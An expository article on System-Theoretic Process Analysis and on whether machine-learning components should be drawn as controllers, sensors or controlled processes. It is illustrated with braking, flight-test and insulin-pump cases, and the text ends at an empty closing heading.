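# Controller, sensor or controlled process: the roles given to machine-learning components in system-theoretic safety analysis

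## Control loops and the steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm, if possible before it is built. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which people, organisations and machines give commands and get information back, and then asks how each command could become dangerous. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The usual guide to the method is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

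The aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely, as Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Researchers have only recently applied it to the most capable AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites three such studies, the earliest from 2024.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most older methods of hazard analysis focus on component failures. In a fault tree, for example, the analyst begins with an accident, works down to the broken parts that could have combined to cause it, and estimates how likely each part is to break. This suits pumps and relays, which wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and Leveson argues that it mostly contributes to losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances they had not thought through.

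STAMP therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when nothing enforces those limits. STAMP counts broken parts among the causes of lost control, along with wrong requirements, missing information, and harmful interactions between working parts.

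The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The lander was supposed to slow itself with descent engines and cut them when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. But the legs shook when they swung out during the descent, and the sensors registered the shaking as a landing. The software shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal they were required to send, and the computer stopped the engines as its specification demanded. On this account, no component had failed.

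The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, names early engine shutdown as the probable cause. The board had "little doubt" about it, but the lander sent no data during its descent and the board could not rule out other causes. It also recorded that a fault-tree analysis done before the landing had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The reviewers did not pursue this because the contractor's description of the software's design and testing satisfied them, but the software later turned out not to behave as intended. Whether anything "failed" therefore depends on whether one judges the software by its specification or by what its makers wanted. The case supports the claim that a spacecraft can crash while its parts meet their specifications, but it is weaker evidence that only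 a control-based method could have caught the problem.

STPA's general record also calls for caution. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry, in a 2026 paper, writing that very few scientific comparisons with it exist and that most of the published ones have methodological weaknesses.

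### One loop and its parts

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it down when a slower car is ahead. Its software is a *controller*, because it issues commands that keep something else within limits. The car, with its engine and brakes, is the *controlled process* that the software acts on. The commands to brake or accelerate are *control actions*. A speed sensor and a forward-facing radar return *feedback*, information about the state of the controlled process.

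The controller contains two further parts. The *process model* is the software's stored estimate of the current situation, for instance that the next car is 40 metres away and getting closer. Leveson and Thomas describe it as the controller's beliefs, using the word for both programs and people. The *control algorithm* is the rule that turns the estimate into a command, such as "brake if the gap will fall below two seconds". For a human controller, engineers usually call these parts the mental model and the procedures or decision-making, but the loop is the same.

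The driver forms a second loop above the first by setting the speed, switching the system off when necessary, and watching the dashboard and the road. A component can have more than one role in this scheme. Here, the cruise-control software is both a controller of the car and a controlled process for the driver.

### The four steps

The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders are not willing to accept. These include death and injury, but Leveson and Thomas also allow the loss of anything else a stakeholder values, such as a company's reputation or the secrecy of sensitive information, so the method also applies to products that cannot physically hurt anyone. The analyst then derives *hazards* from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. For the cruise control, one hazard is that the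 car does not keep a safe distance from other vehicles. An icy road is not a hazard in this sense, because the designers cannot control the weather. "Radar failure" is not one either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who writes causes into the hazards tends to overlook other causes later. The *Handbook* advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint that the system has to satisfy, in this case that the car must keep a safe distance.

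The second step is to draw the *control structure*. Controllers are placed above the things they control, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The diagram can also include other information, such as messages between two controllers at the same level. It shows functional relationships rather than physical connections, so a spoken instruction gets an arrow just as an electrical signal does. The first version usually has little detail. Two or three pilots may share one box marked "flight crew", and the analyst normally adds sensors and actuators (the devices that carry out commands) only in the fourth step.

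Deciding who controls whom can take some judgement. Air traffic control has to respond when a pilot declares an emergency, yet Leveson and Thomas class the pilot's message as feedback. In their view, control involves making decisions in pursuit of a goal, and it goes with authority over whatever is lower down and, typically, supervision of it. Triggering a response is not enough. Control also does not require obedience, so air traffic control remains above pilots in the diagram even though they may disregard an instruction when safety demands it.

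In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. *Unsafe control actions* (UCAs) fall into four types, shown here for the cruise control's command to brake.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake while the gap to a slower car is closing |
| Given | The software brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes only when the gap is already too short |
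| Stopped too soon or held too long | The software releases the brakes before the car has slowed to the speed of the one ahead |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, though they allow for subtypes. A command that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction falls under "given". Every entry must state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because braking is not safe or unsafe in itself. These must be the real circumstances, so "The software does not brake when it wrongly believes the road is clear" is badly formed. The false belief is a cause and belongs to the next step. The analyst also cannot drop an entry because a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case method, so even if the driver might brake in time, the analyst has to assume that the driver might not.

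The fourth step identifies *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how an appropriate command could fail to have its effect. The *Handbook* gives four places to look for these scenarios, and the first row of the table can serve as an example for all four.

- The controller. The radar shows the slower car correctly and the software still does not brake. It may have lost power, or its algorithm may ignore stationary objects so that the car does not brake for road signs, or it may misinterpret a correct reading and so hold a false process model.
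- Feedback and other information. Snow covers the radar, the reading arrives late, or the designers never provided a sensor for the thing that matters.
- The control path. The software sends the command to brake, but a wiring fault keeps it from the brakes, or the actuator responds too slowly.
- The controlled process. The brakes engage as commanded and the car slides on a wet road.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) has since turned the four places into four formal classes, each defined by a condition. In the first class, the controller received correct information and still acted unsafely, so the analyst has to ask why it would make that decision. In the second, the information was wrong. In the third, the controller acted properly, but the controlled process received something other than what the controller sent. In the fourth, the controller also acted properly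 and the process received what was sent, but behaved as if it had received something else. Thomas illustrates the second class with the Mars Polar Lander. If its touchdown sensor worked as specified and still reported a landing in mid-air, the cause must lie in the specification, which was to detect vibration above a threshold.

### Where learned models fit badly

An engineer wrote the braking rule in the example above, and another engineer can read it. A *learned model* is a component whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or to a reward rather than from written rules. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs score well on examples or earn enough reward. The engineers choose the examples, the scoring and the general form of the model, but not its response to each input. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical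 Systems* (2026) describes a gradual shift in control engineering from controllers that calculate with an explicit physical model, to controllers that fit such a model to data, to controllers that learn the control law itself. The paper warns that this last kind gives up the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems need.

The scheme of controller, process model and control algorithm assumes a specified algorithm, which a learned model lacks. The three flaws that the *Handbook* lists for control algorithms all depend on this assumption: the programmers may have implemented the specified algorithm wrongly, the specified algorithm may itself be wrong, or it may become inadequate over time. Developers of a learned model have an intention and can observe the model's behaviour, but no document specifies what the model should do in each case.

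The process model is also hard to find in a large neural network. In ordinary software, Leveson notes, it may consist of program variables, which an engineer can look up. Leveson and Thomas extend the idea to the tuning constants of a PID controller, a common industrial type with three adjustable terms, and interpret them as beliefs about how the controlled process responds. Three constants can be interpreted this way, but while a large neural network may well contain something that functions as a process model, it is spread over a great many parameters that nobody has labelled.

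People have no written algorithm either, and STPA has always included them. Analysts ask about their training, procedures and expectations. Leveson does this for the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The operators increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot, and she explains this by their beliefs that alarms and pressure swings were normal during start-up, that the reactor was warming too slowly, and that a runaway reaction was impossible. This suggests that STPA can be used even when a controller's inner workings can't be inspected. But an analyst can learn about a human operator from interviews, work instructions and general knowledge of how people behave, while the evidence about a learned model is mostly its training data and test results.

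Retraining a model can change its responses in ways nobody intended, so an analysis of the old version may not hold for the new one. These changes are harder to review than a programmer's edit to a rule, where a reviewer can see which rule changed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes data scientists who modify large language models (learned models that produce text) in its control structure. It treats the modification as a control action and lists the ways that action can be unsafe, along with its loss scenarios.

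In that diagram the data scientists are the controller and the language model is the controlled process, but a learned model could have a different role in other diagrams. A neural network that detects vehicles in camera images looks like part of the feedback path. One that sets the braking force looks like a controller, and so might the language model once someone connects it to tools and lets it act. Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results. Still, the model's role determines which control actions the third step examines, so the analyst has to settle it before then.

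## What assigning a role changes in the analysis

An unsafe control action always names a controller, and most of the effects of assigning a role follow from that. Leveson and Thomas build each entry from five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. An analyst who draws a learned model as a controller therefore checks each of its commands against all four types and records the dangerous cases with the model as their source. If the analyst draws the model as a sensor instead, they write nothing about it at this stage, when sensors are usually not yet in the diagram. The model first comes up in the fourth step, as one possible reason why another component gave an unsafe command.

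A component's role also affects how it gets its requirements. The analyst inverts every unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller it names. In the *Handbook*'s aircraft example, the entry "the automatic brake acts too late after touchdown" becomes a rule that the automatic brake must act within a set number of seconds. A sensor gets no constraint this way, but it may still get a requirement from a loss scenario if the analyst traces the scenario back to the sensor.

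In the fourth step, analysts also treat bad commands and bad feedback differently. If a controller acted unsafely because of a command from a higher controller, the analyst can refer back to the higher controller's entries from the third step, which already cover that case. If the cause was misleading feedback, there are no earlier entries, so the analyst has to work out at this step why the feedback was wrong.

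Thomas gives this search more structure. He lists the ways a controller's belief can go wrong: it never changes when it should, it changes to something false, it changes too early or too late, or the updates stop too soon or go on too long. He pairs each with a matching fault in the feedback. This list applies the four types of unsafe control action to information. In this newer version, a sensor has its own table, but the table is part of a scenario about another component.

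### The loop in symbols

A little notation shows what moves when the role changes. Let x be the true state of the controlled process, y what the instruments measure, x̂ the estimate that the controller works with, and u the command it sends. Then

y = h(x),  x̂ = f(y),  u = g(x̂)

and the command u changes x, which closes the loop. In STPA's terms, x̂ is the content of the process model and g is the control algorithm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) draws the same parallel: in traditional control engineering, the process model might be some form of estimation and the control algorithm any conventional controller design.

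A learned function also has parameters, written θ. Assigning a role amounts to deciding where θ goes.

In the sensor role, the learned part is the estimator, x̂ = f(y; θ). An engineer still writes the decision rule g, and a reviewer can check what it will do with any given estimate. Errors in θ can affect the brakes only through a wrong estimate.

When a machine-learning component is the controller, it learns the decision rule u = g(x̂; θ), where u is the command, x̂ is the state estimate and θ are the learned parameters. The command can be dangerous even when the estimate is perfectly accurate, and reviewers cannot tell when this will happen by reading the rule.

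In the controlled-process role, θ takes the place of x. Developers act on it by choosing data, setting penalties and running the training, and they get test results back. The loop is θ′ = T(θ, v), where v is what the developers do, T is the training process and θ′ is the next version of the model. STPA does not rule out such a loop. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* notes that the method encourages analysts to consider non-technical controllers, including training, human oversight and government regulation.

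The model's parameters, θ, are a constant in the operation loop, where the car drives, and a changing state in the development loop, where people build the model. Analysts can usually study the two loops separately because the operation loop runs in fractions of a second and the development loop in weeks or months. They can't separate them if the model keeps learning after release, because θ then changes in both.

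The notation also shows why the line between sensor and controller can be hard to draw. The car's behavior depends only on the whole chain from y to u, and an analyst can often divide that chain into estimation followed by decision at more than one point.

### One late braking, drawn three ways

This example is invented. A car's automatic emergency braking system consists of three pieces of software. Tracking software turns radar and camera readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A neural network takes the list and returns a collision-risk score between 0 and 1. Braking software applies the brakes when the score goes above 0.8.

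The car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop, so it must start within 0.57 seconds. It starts after one second and hits the pedestrian at about 35 kilometres an hour. The hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people on the road.

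One analyst treats the score as information about the road, which makes the network a sensor and the braking software the controller. The unsafe control action is that the braking software starts to brake too late while a pedestrian is crossing 20 metres ahead. In one loss scenario, the tracking software lists the pedestrian at once, but the score stays below 0.8 for most of a second because the training recordings contained few people stepping out from between parked cars. The braking software then acts correctly on a wrong score. The resulting requirement is that the score must pass 0.8 within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian entering the car's path, even if parked cars hid the pedestrian until then.

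Another analyst treats a score above 0.8 as the command to brake. The network is now the controller, and the braking software is an actuator that carries out the command. The unsafe control action is almost the same: "The network commands braking too late while a pedestrian is crossing 20 metres ahead." But since the network's input was correct, the analyst has to explain why the command would come late. One possible reason is that the developers penalised needless braking heavily during training, so the score rises only when a collision is nearly certain. The analyst therefore limits the network's authority by requiring a separate, written rule that applies the brakes once the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance plus a margin, whatever the score.

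A third analyst looks at the company that makes the system. The developers are the controllers, the network is the controlled process, and the two control actions are training the network and releasing it to cars. One unsafe control action is releasing a new version too early, before testing it on pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. In the loss scenario, the standard test set contains hardly any such cases. The only change in the results is fewer false alarms, so the developers believe the new version is an improvement. The requirement is that they must not release a version until it has passed a fixed set of tests with such pedestrians.

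In the third step, the analyst has four prompts for each control action, one for each type.

| Role of the network | Control actions | Prompts | Prompts with the network as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Brake | 4 | 0 |
| Controller | Brake | 4 | 4 |
| Controlled process | Train, release | 8 | 0 |

Changing the network's role from sensor to controller moves the four existing prompts from the braking software to the network, so the total here stays the same. If the braking software had its own decision to make, such as whether to hold back because another car is close behind, it would be a second controller below the network, and there would be eight prompts.

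These counts are a poor guide to how many hazards an analyst will find. One prompt can lead to several entries or to none. The total also depends on how the analyst divides up the commands. Leveson and Thomas show that braking can be modelled as one continuous command, which can end too soon, or as separate commands to start and stop braking, to which duration doesn't apply. The second version has more control actions, but both cover the same problems.

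Leveson and Thomas tell beginners not to worry much about who controls whom, because a later step can make up for a mistake. An analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will not consider in the third step what happens if the signal is missing or late. But the fourth step covers missing and late feedback, so the analyst will find the same scenarios there. The braking example partly supports this. An analyst who has drawn the network as a sensor and asks why the score stayed low could well discover the heavy penalty for needless braking.

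However, the argument depends on a thorough fourth step, which Thomas's experience suggests is hard to count on. He lists more than a dozen trials of his newer procedure for that step, in aviation, cars, space, nuclear power and software, and reports that it found overlooked scenarios or causes in every one. He is assessing his own method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, if analysts regularly missed scenarios under the older procedure, they can't rely on the fourth step to recover everything the third step left out.

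The argument also applies only when an arrow is in the diagram but has the wrong label, not when the arrow is missing. Someone who draws only the car and the road may identify poor training data as a cause, but nothing prompts them to ask what happens if the developers release a version too early or fail to release a needed correction. Someone who draws only the company leaves out the command to brake. The choice between sensor and controller therefore probably matters less than the choice of which loop to draw.

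### Tests for choosing a role

The simplest test for assigning roles is to decide, for each pair of components, which one constrains the other. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to machine learning, uses this test to build the control hierarchy. It defines a control action as a constraint that a controller puts on a controlled process. Anything that passes between components without constraining them is an input or an output. A training dataset is an input, and so is the advice that a physician gives a data scientist as a collaborator. The analyst draws these exchanges as horizontal arrows and does not examine them in the third step.

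Leveson and Thomas's tests of goals and authority can give a different answer. A signal that reports a high temperature may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the signal is still feedback, because its sender need not be responsible for the goal it serves. But Leveson and Thomas count even indirect influence as control if it is backed by authority, as when a manager sets priorities or an airline writes the standard procedures for its pilots. The breadth of each party's responsibility helps to order the levels. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to trigger the brakes on landing, the crew decides when to land, and air traffic control keeps many aircraft apart.

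These tests give conflicting results for the risk network in the braking example. The network looks like a controller because its score constrains the braking software, which must brake when the score passes 0.8. But the network is not responsible for stopping the car, and someone else chose the threshold. In those respects, the score resembles the temperature signal, and the network looks like a sensor.

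Asking what else the braking software can take into account helps identify the controller. If the software weighs the network's score against the distance to the car behind and can decline to brake, it makes the decision, and the score is one of its inputs. If it can only pass the signal on, an analyst who calls it the controller will apply the four prompts to a component that decides nothing. In that case it is more useful to draw the network as the controller, because its output determines whether the car brakes.

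Rismani and colleagues also give four conditions for a controller, which an analyst can use to check the choice of role. A controller has a goal, actions it can take to reach that goal, real-time observations of what it needs to know, and some broader understanding of the process and of how control affects it. The risk network does badly on the third condition, because it receives a list of objects but no information about whether the car has begun to brake. An analyst who has drawn the network as a controller is likely to notice this gap, since every controller in the diagram should have feedback about what it controls. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands took effect. An analyst is less likely to raise the question for a sensor, because sensors aren't expected to receive feedback about what happens to their readings.

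All these tests assume that each box does one kind of job. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which surveys STPA studies of systems with learned components and proposes a variant called DeepSTPA, found that none of the surveyed studies divided the system into anything smaller than a whole component. If one component both estimates and decides, an analyst working at that level has to give it a single role, which will not fit part of what it does.

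### PHASE and components that change roles

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) by applying STPA to three systems: a linear model that warns of infection in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering different parts of its development and use. They chose these boundaries because developers control data and design choices but not what a model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would leave out most of what anyone can change.

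PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but broadens what they cover. Its losses include harms such as lost privacy or creativity, and its unsafe control actions include poor design decisions and coordination failures between teams as well as malfunctions. It also adds loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use of a model outpace the safeguards around it. Rismani and colleagues consider these scenarios unique to AI. That claim is somewhat overstated, because the *Handbook* already lists control algorithms that become inadequate over time. The difference may be frequency, since developers can retrain a model far more often than an airline replaces its brake computers.

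Rismani and colleagues' main claim about roles is that some components of AI systems have no fixed role. An AI assistant may be a controlled process while it supports a person's decisions, and in effect become a controller once an organisation requires people to follow its output. Analysts should therefore draw control relationships for a particular context, and Rismani and colleagues warn that fixed roles obscure important sources of risk. Their evidence is their own nine diagrams. The lead author carried out the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and she checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This shows that one team found it useful to change roles between contexts, but not that another team would have changed the same ones.

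The role assigned to a filter varies between the guideline's worked table, the main text and the supplement. In the table, a classifier that removes outliers from a training dataset is the controller, and the dataset is the controlled process. As with any other controller, the table lists what the classifier may do wrong. It may remove too many records, run before anyone has dealt with missing values, or keep removing data while the system is in use. The main text describes a text-to-image product's safety filters, which screen prompts and finished images, as controlled processes, but the supplement calls the classifiers that do this screening automated controllers.

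Part of this variation comes only from hierarchy. A team chooses a filter's threshold, and the filter determines which records stay in the dataset. The filter is a controlled process for the team and a controller of the data, at the same time and in the same context. The cruise-control software had the same two roles between the driver and the car. A role in this sense belongs to a connection between two components, so a component has one role for each of its connections.

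An analyst can therefore include both the development loop and the operation loop. In the braking example, one diagram could have the developers above the network and the network above the car. It would contain three control actions (train, release and brake) and so twelve prompts. Analysing both loops takes more time, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts even in the industries that already use it.

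Calling a component a controller also does not guarantee that its actions are analysed. One of the text-to-image diagrams covers the preparation of training data. It includes data filtering as an automated controller and has six control actions. Rismani and colleagues analysed four of them, all performed by people: setting requirements for the filtering, setting requirements for the dataset, designing new filters and choosing thresholds. They did not analyse the filter's own action, removing data, although the effects of a badly designed filter come up under the choices that people make about it. In the insulin case, by contrast, the continuous glucose monitor counts as a controller, so its inaccurate readings have entries in the third step that a sensor would not normally get.

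Whether a particular output is a command or a piece of information depends partly on context, since hierarchy does not settle it. When an organisation makes an assistant's output binding, Rismani and colleagues move the assistant above the user. In their infection-warning case, making the alarm mandatory turns it into a control action, which raises the total from two to three. The analyst then has to consider what happens if the alarm is missing, false, late or too frequent.

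But the authority in such a case comes from the organisation, which made the rule and could withdraw it. By Leveson and Thomas's tests, an analyst could just as well put the organisation above the user, with "follow the assistant" as its control action, and treat the assistant's output as information. This drawing shows a different danger, which is that the organisation keeps the rule after the assistant has become unreliable. An analyst who suspects both problems can put both arrows in the same diagram.

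## The learned model as the controller

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, by Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues, analyses a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The team did the analysis before the system was built, so that the results could shape its design. They describe it as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with *run-time assurance*, in which separate software or a person monitors the controller in flight and steps in when necessary.

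### The "Have Leash" flight test

Hobbs and colleagues call their hypothetical flight test "Have Leash". Human pilots take off in two aircraft and fly them to a test range. One aircraft, the flight lead, then flies manoeuvres its pilot planned in advance. The other, the wingman, starts some distance away, and the network has to bring it to a set position beside or behind the lead and keep it there. The network learns to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with rewards for good behaviour and penalties for bad.

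The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. Both can run experimental control software with a safety pilot on board who can take over at any time. A test engineer on board switches the network on and off for each test.

The control structure has the ground station at the top, the flight lead below it and the wingman at the bottom. This is the order expected in real operations, where the lead would command an unmanned wingman. During the test, any of the three can stop the flight, and the wingman's safety pilot has final authority.

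The wingman's network receives the positions and motion of both aircraft, calculates pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands, and sends them to a filter. The filter changes any command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or out of the permitted airspace. A switch, the control selector, then sends either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft. An envelope protection monitor sets the switch, giving control to the pilot when the pilot asks for it or when a quantity such as airspeed or roll goes beyond a fixed limit.

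Hobbs and colleagues list five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They derive six hazards. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave the permitted airspace, or manoeuvre violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage itself. It may also fail to keep its data or fail to carry out the planned operations. The last two hazards lead only to the loss of the mission, but a failed mission means taking the risks of another flight.

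The team wrote four *soft safety constraints* for conditions that did not fit this list because they are dangerous mainly when they persist. For example, a wingman may cross the lead's jet wash quickly without trouble but may lose control if it stays there. Developers use these constraints to shape the network's training, and the safety pilot watches for violations in flight.

### How the filter changes a command

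The filter changes the network's command as little as it can while keeping the aircraft safe. Let x be the state of the two aircraft, u_des the command from the network and u_act the command that the filter sends on. Then

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M

Each of the M *barrier constraints* BC_i comes from a function h_i(x) that is zero or positive as long as the aircraft is safe in some respect:

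BC_i(x, u) = dh_i/dt + α(h_i)

Here dh_i/dt is the rate at which h_i would change under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint lets h_i fall quickly when it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all when it is zero.

In a simplified, invented example, the wingman approaches the lead in a straight line and must stay at least 100 metres away. The gap is d, the command u is the closing speed, and h = d − 100. Since the gap shrinks at the rate u, dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 0.2h, the constraint becomes u ≤ 0.2(d − 100).

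The highest permitted closing speed is 8 metres per second at a gap of 140 metres, 2 at 110 metres and zero at 100 metres. If the network commands 15 at 140 metres, the filter sends 8, the nearest permitted value. It passes a command of 5 unchanged. The real design has four quantities to adjust, so the filter looks for the permitted combination with the smallest sum of squared changes.

This version assumes that the aircraft can change its closing speed instantly. If it can only slow down by 2 metres per second every second, an aircraft closing at 15 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop closing. At a gap of 140 metres, it has only 40 metres left before the limit, so it will break the limit even though its current distance is acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe states as those from which the aircraft can remain safe. Here, h has to include the stopping distance,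 and the filter has to act earlier.

### Where the requirements fall

Hobbs and colleagues list nine links between the aircraft and the ground, and 17 signals inside the wingman. Their appendix, which they describe as work in progress, has tables for eight of these. The tables contain 69 unsafe control actions and 86 requirements, counting each multi-row entry once.

| Signal | Unsafe control actions | Requirements |
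|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | 4 | 5 |
| Filter to control selector | 5 | 16 |
| Control selector to aircraft | 4 | 9 |
| Aircraft's state estimate to the other components | 3 | 3 |
| Safety pilot to control selector | 5 | 5 |
| Envelope monitor to control selector | 4 | 4 |
| Envelope monitor's status to pilot | 2 | 2 |
| Flight lead to wingman | 42 | 42 |

The following entries, in shortened form, are typical of the wingman's tables.

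| Unsafe control action | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the filter no command | The network component has a fault | The component outputs a default value, and the pilot gets a warning |
| The network gives its command too early or too late | It is out of step with the aircraft and the filter | All three use the same clock |
| The filter gives a command that breaks a safety limit | It received a wrong position report | The filter checks whether its inputs are plausible and alerts the pilot if not |
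| The monitor hands control to the pilot when nobody asked and no limit was broken | The aircraft is close to a limit and the readings are noisy | Developers train the network to stay within the limits despite noise, and the filter does the same |
| The pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | The pilot ends the test if distracted or unable to see the lead for too long |

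The analysis has one entry for the neural network giving a bad command, the danger most people would associate with such a network. The entry has one scenario, in which the network was trained without regard to the safety constraints. The requirement is to penalise violations during training, to train with run-time assurance in place, or both. The matching entry for the filter has nine scenarios, including one in which the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector designed for knots.

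Only three of the 86 requirements concern how developers train the network, and two of those have the same wording. Under a fourth, the network and the filter must tolerate noise and gaps in the data. The others that mention the network cover ordinary engineering, such as shared clocks and data recording. Most of the safety requirements therefore apply to the parts around the network.

This is partly the purpose of run-time assurance, which is meant to let a controller fly that nobody can verify. It also means the analysis is not very specific to neural networks, since nearly all of the tables would still apply if another untrusted controller replaced the network. The test plan includes flights with a scripted controller in the network's place.

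The drawback is that the surrounding parts have to be very good. The filter must work across the whole range of flight conditions that the monitor allows. It has no information about jet wash, so the safety pilot has to watch for that. Several other requirements also rely on the pilot, and some are weak. For example, a rule that a distracted pilot should end the test only works if the pilot notices the distraction. The wingman stands in for an aircraft that will eventually fly with nobody on board, and someone or something else will then have to take over the pilot's duties. Hobbs and colleagues limit their analysis to the flight test and note that an operational system would need more.

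### Feedback in the third step

The *Handbook* applies the four types of unsafe control action only to commands, but Hobbs and colleagues apply them to "control actions or feedback". Their analysis therefore has separate entries for when the aircraft's state estimate is wrong, missing or late, as it would for a command.

This change accounts for much of the length of their tables. Of the 69 entries, 36 concern reports of an aircraft's state or a system's status, and 31 of those are about the lead's position report. For each item in that report, such as airspeed, acceleration, wind or remaining fuel, the team mostly asked what would happen if it was wrong or missing.

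The benefit is that information sources already get requirements in the third step. One example is the entry on the envelope monitor's status. If the monitor wrongly reports that it has not engaged, the pilot may not realise that they need to fly the aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements are repetitive. The same few recur for almost every item in the position report, and they seem to have been copied from one item to another. For example, if the lead finds an unreasonable value for its remaining fuel, it must report an invalid "orientation rate", and the same error occurs for nine other items. A single entry for the whole report, listing its contents, would probably have been just as useful. The large total is therefore a poor measure of how much the analysis revealed about the network or anything else.

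### A network in a real aircraft

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie*, the same algorithms had flown the X-62A, one of the candidates for Have Leash, in December 2022. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how a flight-test team applied STPA before the XQ-58A flight. The analysis took eleven days over three sessions, including training in the method.

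The team treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards were enough to handle this behavior. The aircraft limited the size of each command and disabled the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The developers had trained the network to stay within limits. The network could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time.

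The analysis found three gaps. The command limiters restricted each command separately, so they could not stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands or a series of commands that caused growing oscillations in the aircraft's motion. The bounds for disabling the network were hard to change, and the team could test the mechanism only by taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot could not directly see what the network was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode.

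A filter like the one in Have Leash could deal with part of the first gap, because it checks the whole command against the state of the aircraft. It might not stop the swinging, which depends on a sequence of commands. The third gap resembles Hobbs and colleagues' entry about the envelope monitor's status. Both analyses, one of a planned aircraft and one of a real one, found that a pilot might not know who or what was controlling the aircraft.

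Bowers and Thomas conclude that the safeguards were effective but would not have prevented every likely problem. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to close some gaps with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA during design. They were assessing their own work and do not compare it with another method.

### An insulin dose with nobody in the loop

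In Have Leash, a filter, a monitor and a pilot can all overrule the network. The main diagram of the insulin case by Rismani and colleagues shows no such layers. The case concerns an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and injects insulin automatically. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement-learning agent to adjust the dose to each patient. The lead analyst worked with two specialists in reinforcement learning, one of whom had developed such algorithms for insulin.

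The team drew one diagram for the device in operation, one for the design of the agent and one for the device's place in patient care. The system boundary in the first diagram includes the agent, the pump, the glucose monitor and the patient, who receives insulin and supplies readings but makes no decisions. The two hazards are that the device gives a larger dose than the patient needs at that time, or a smaller one.

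This diagram has four control actions: the agent sets the amount of insulin, the agent sets the time of delivery, the pump delivers the insulin, and the monitor reports the glucose level. The team found 17 unsafe control actions. For instance, the agent may set too large a dose or delay a dose, or the pump may deliver insulin at the wrong time because a command was wrong or missing.

Seven loss scenarios explain these actions. Five of them involve the equipment around the agent:

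- the monitor gives wrong readings
- the monitor is physically broken
- the monitor takes readings too often or too rarely
- the pump, its valves or its tubes are damaged
- the pump's controller does not match the agent's commands

The remaining two are poor design or training of the agent and a poorly designed reward. Both are failures of development, but the first diagram does not include the developer. The team therefore included the developer in the second diagram, where choosing the reward is a control action.

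The third diagram shows the whole device as one controller of the patient, alongside a physician and a caregiver. The physician may prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient, and the caregiver may misread an alert or fail to step in. An analyst who drew only the first diagram would not have listed a failure to step in, because nobody in that diagram can step in.

### What the role brings out and what it hides

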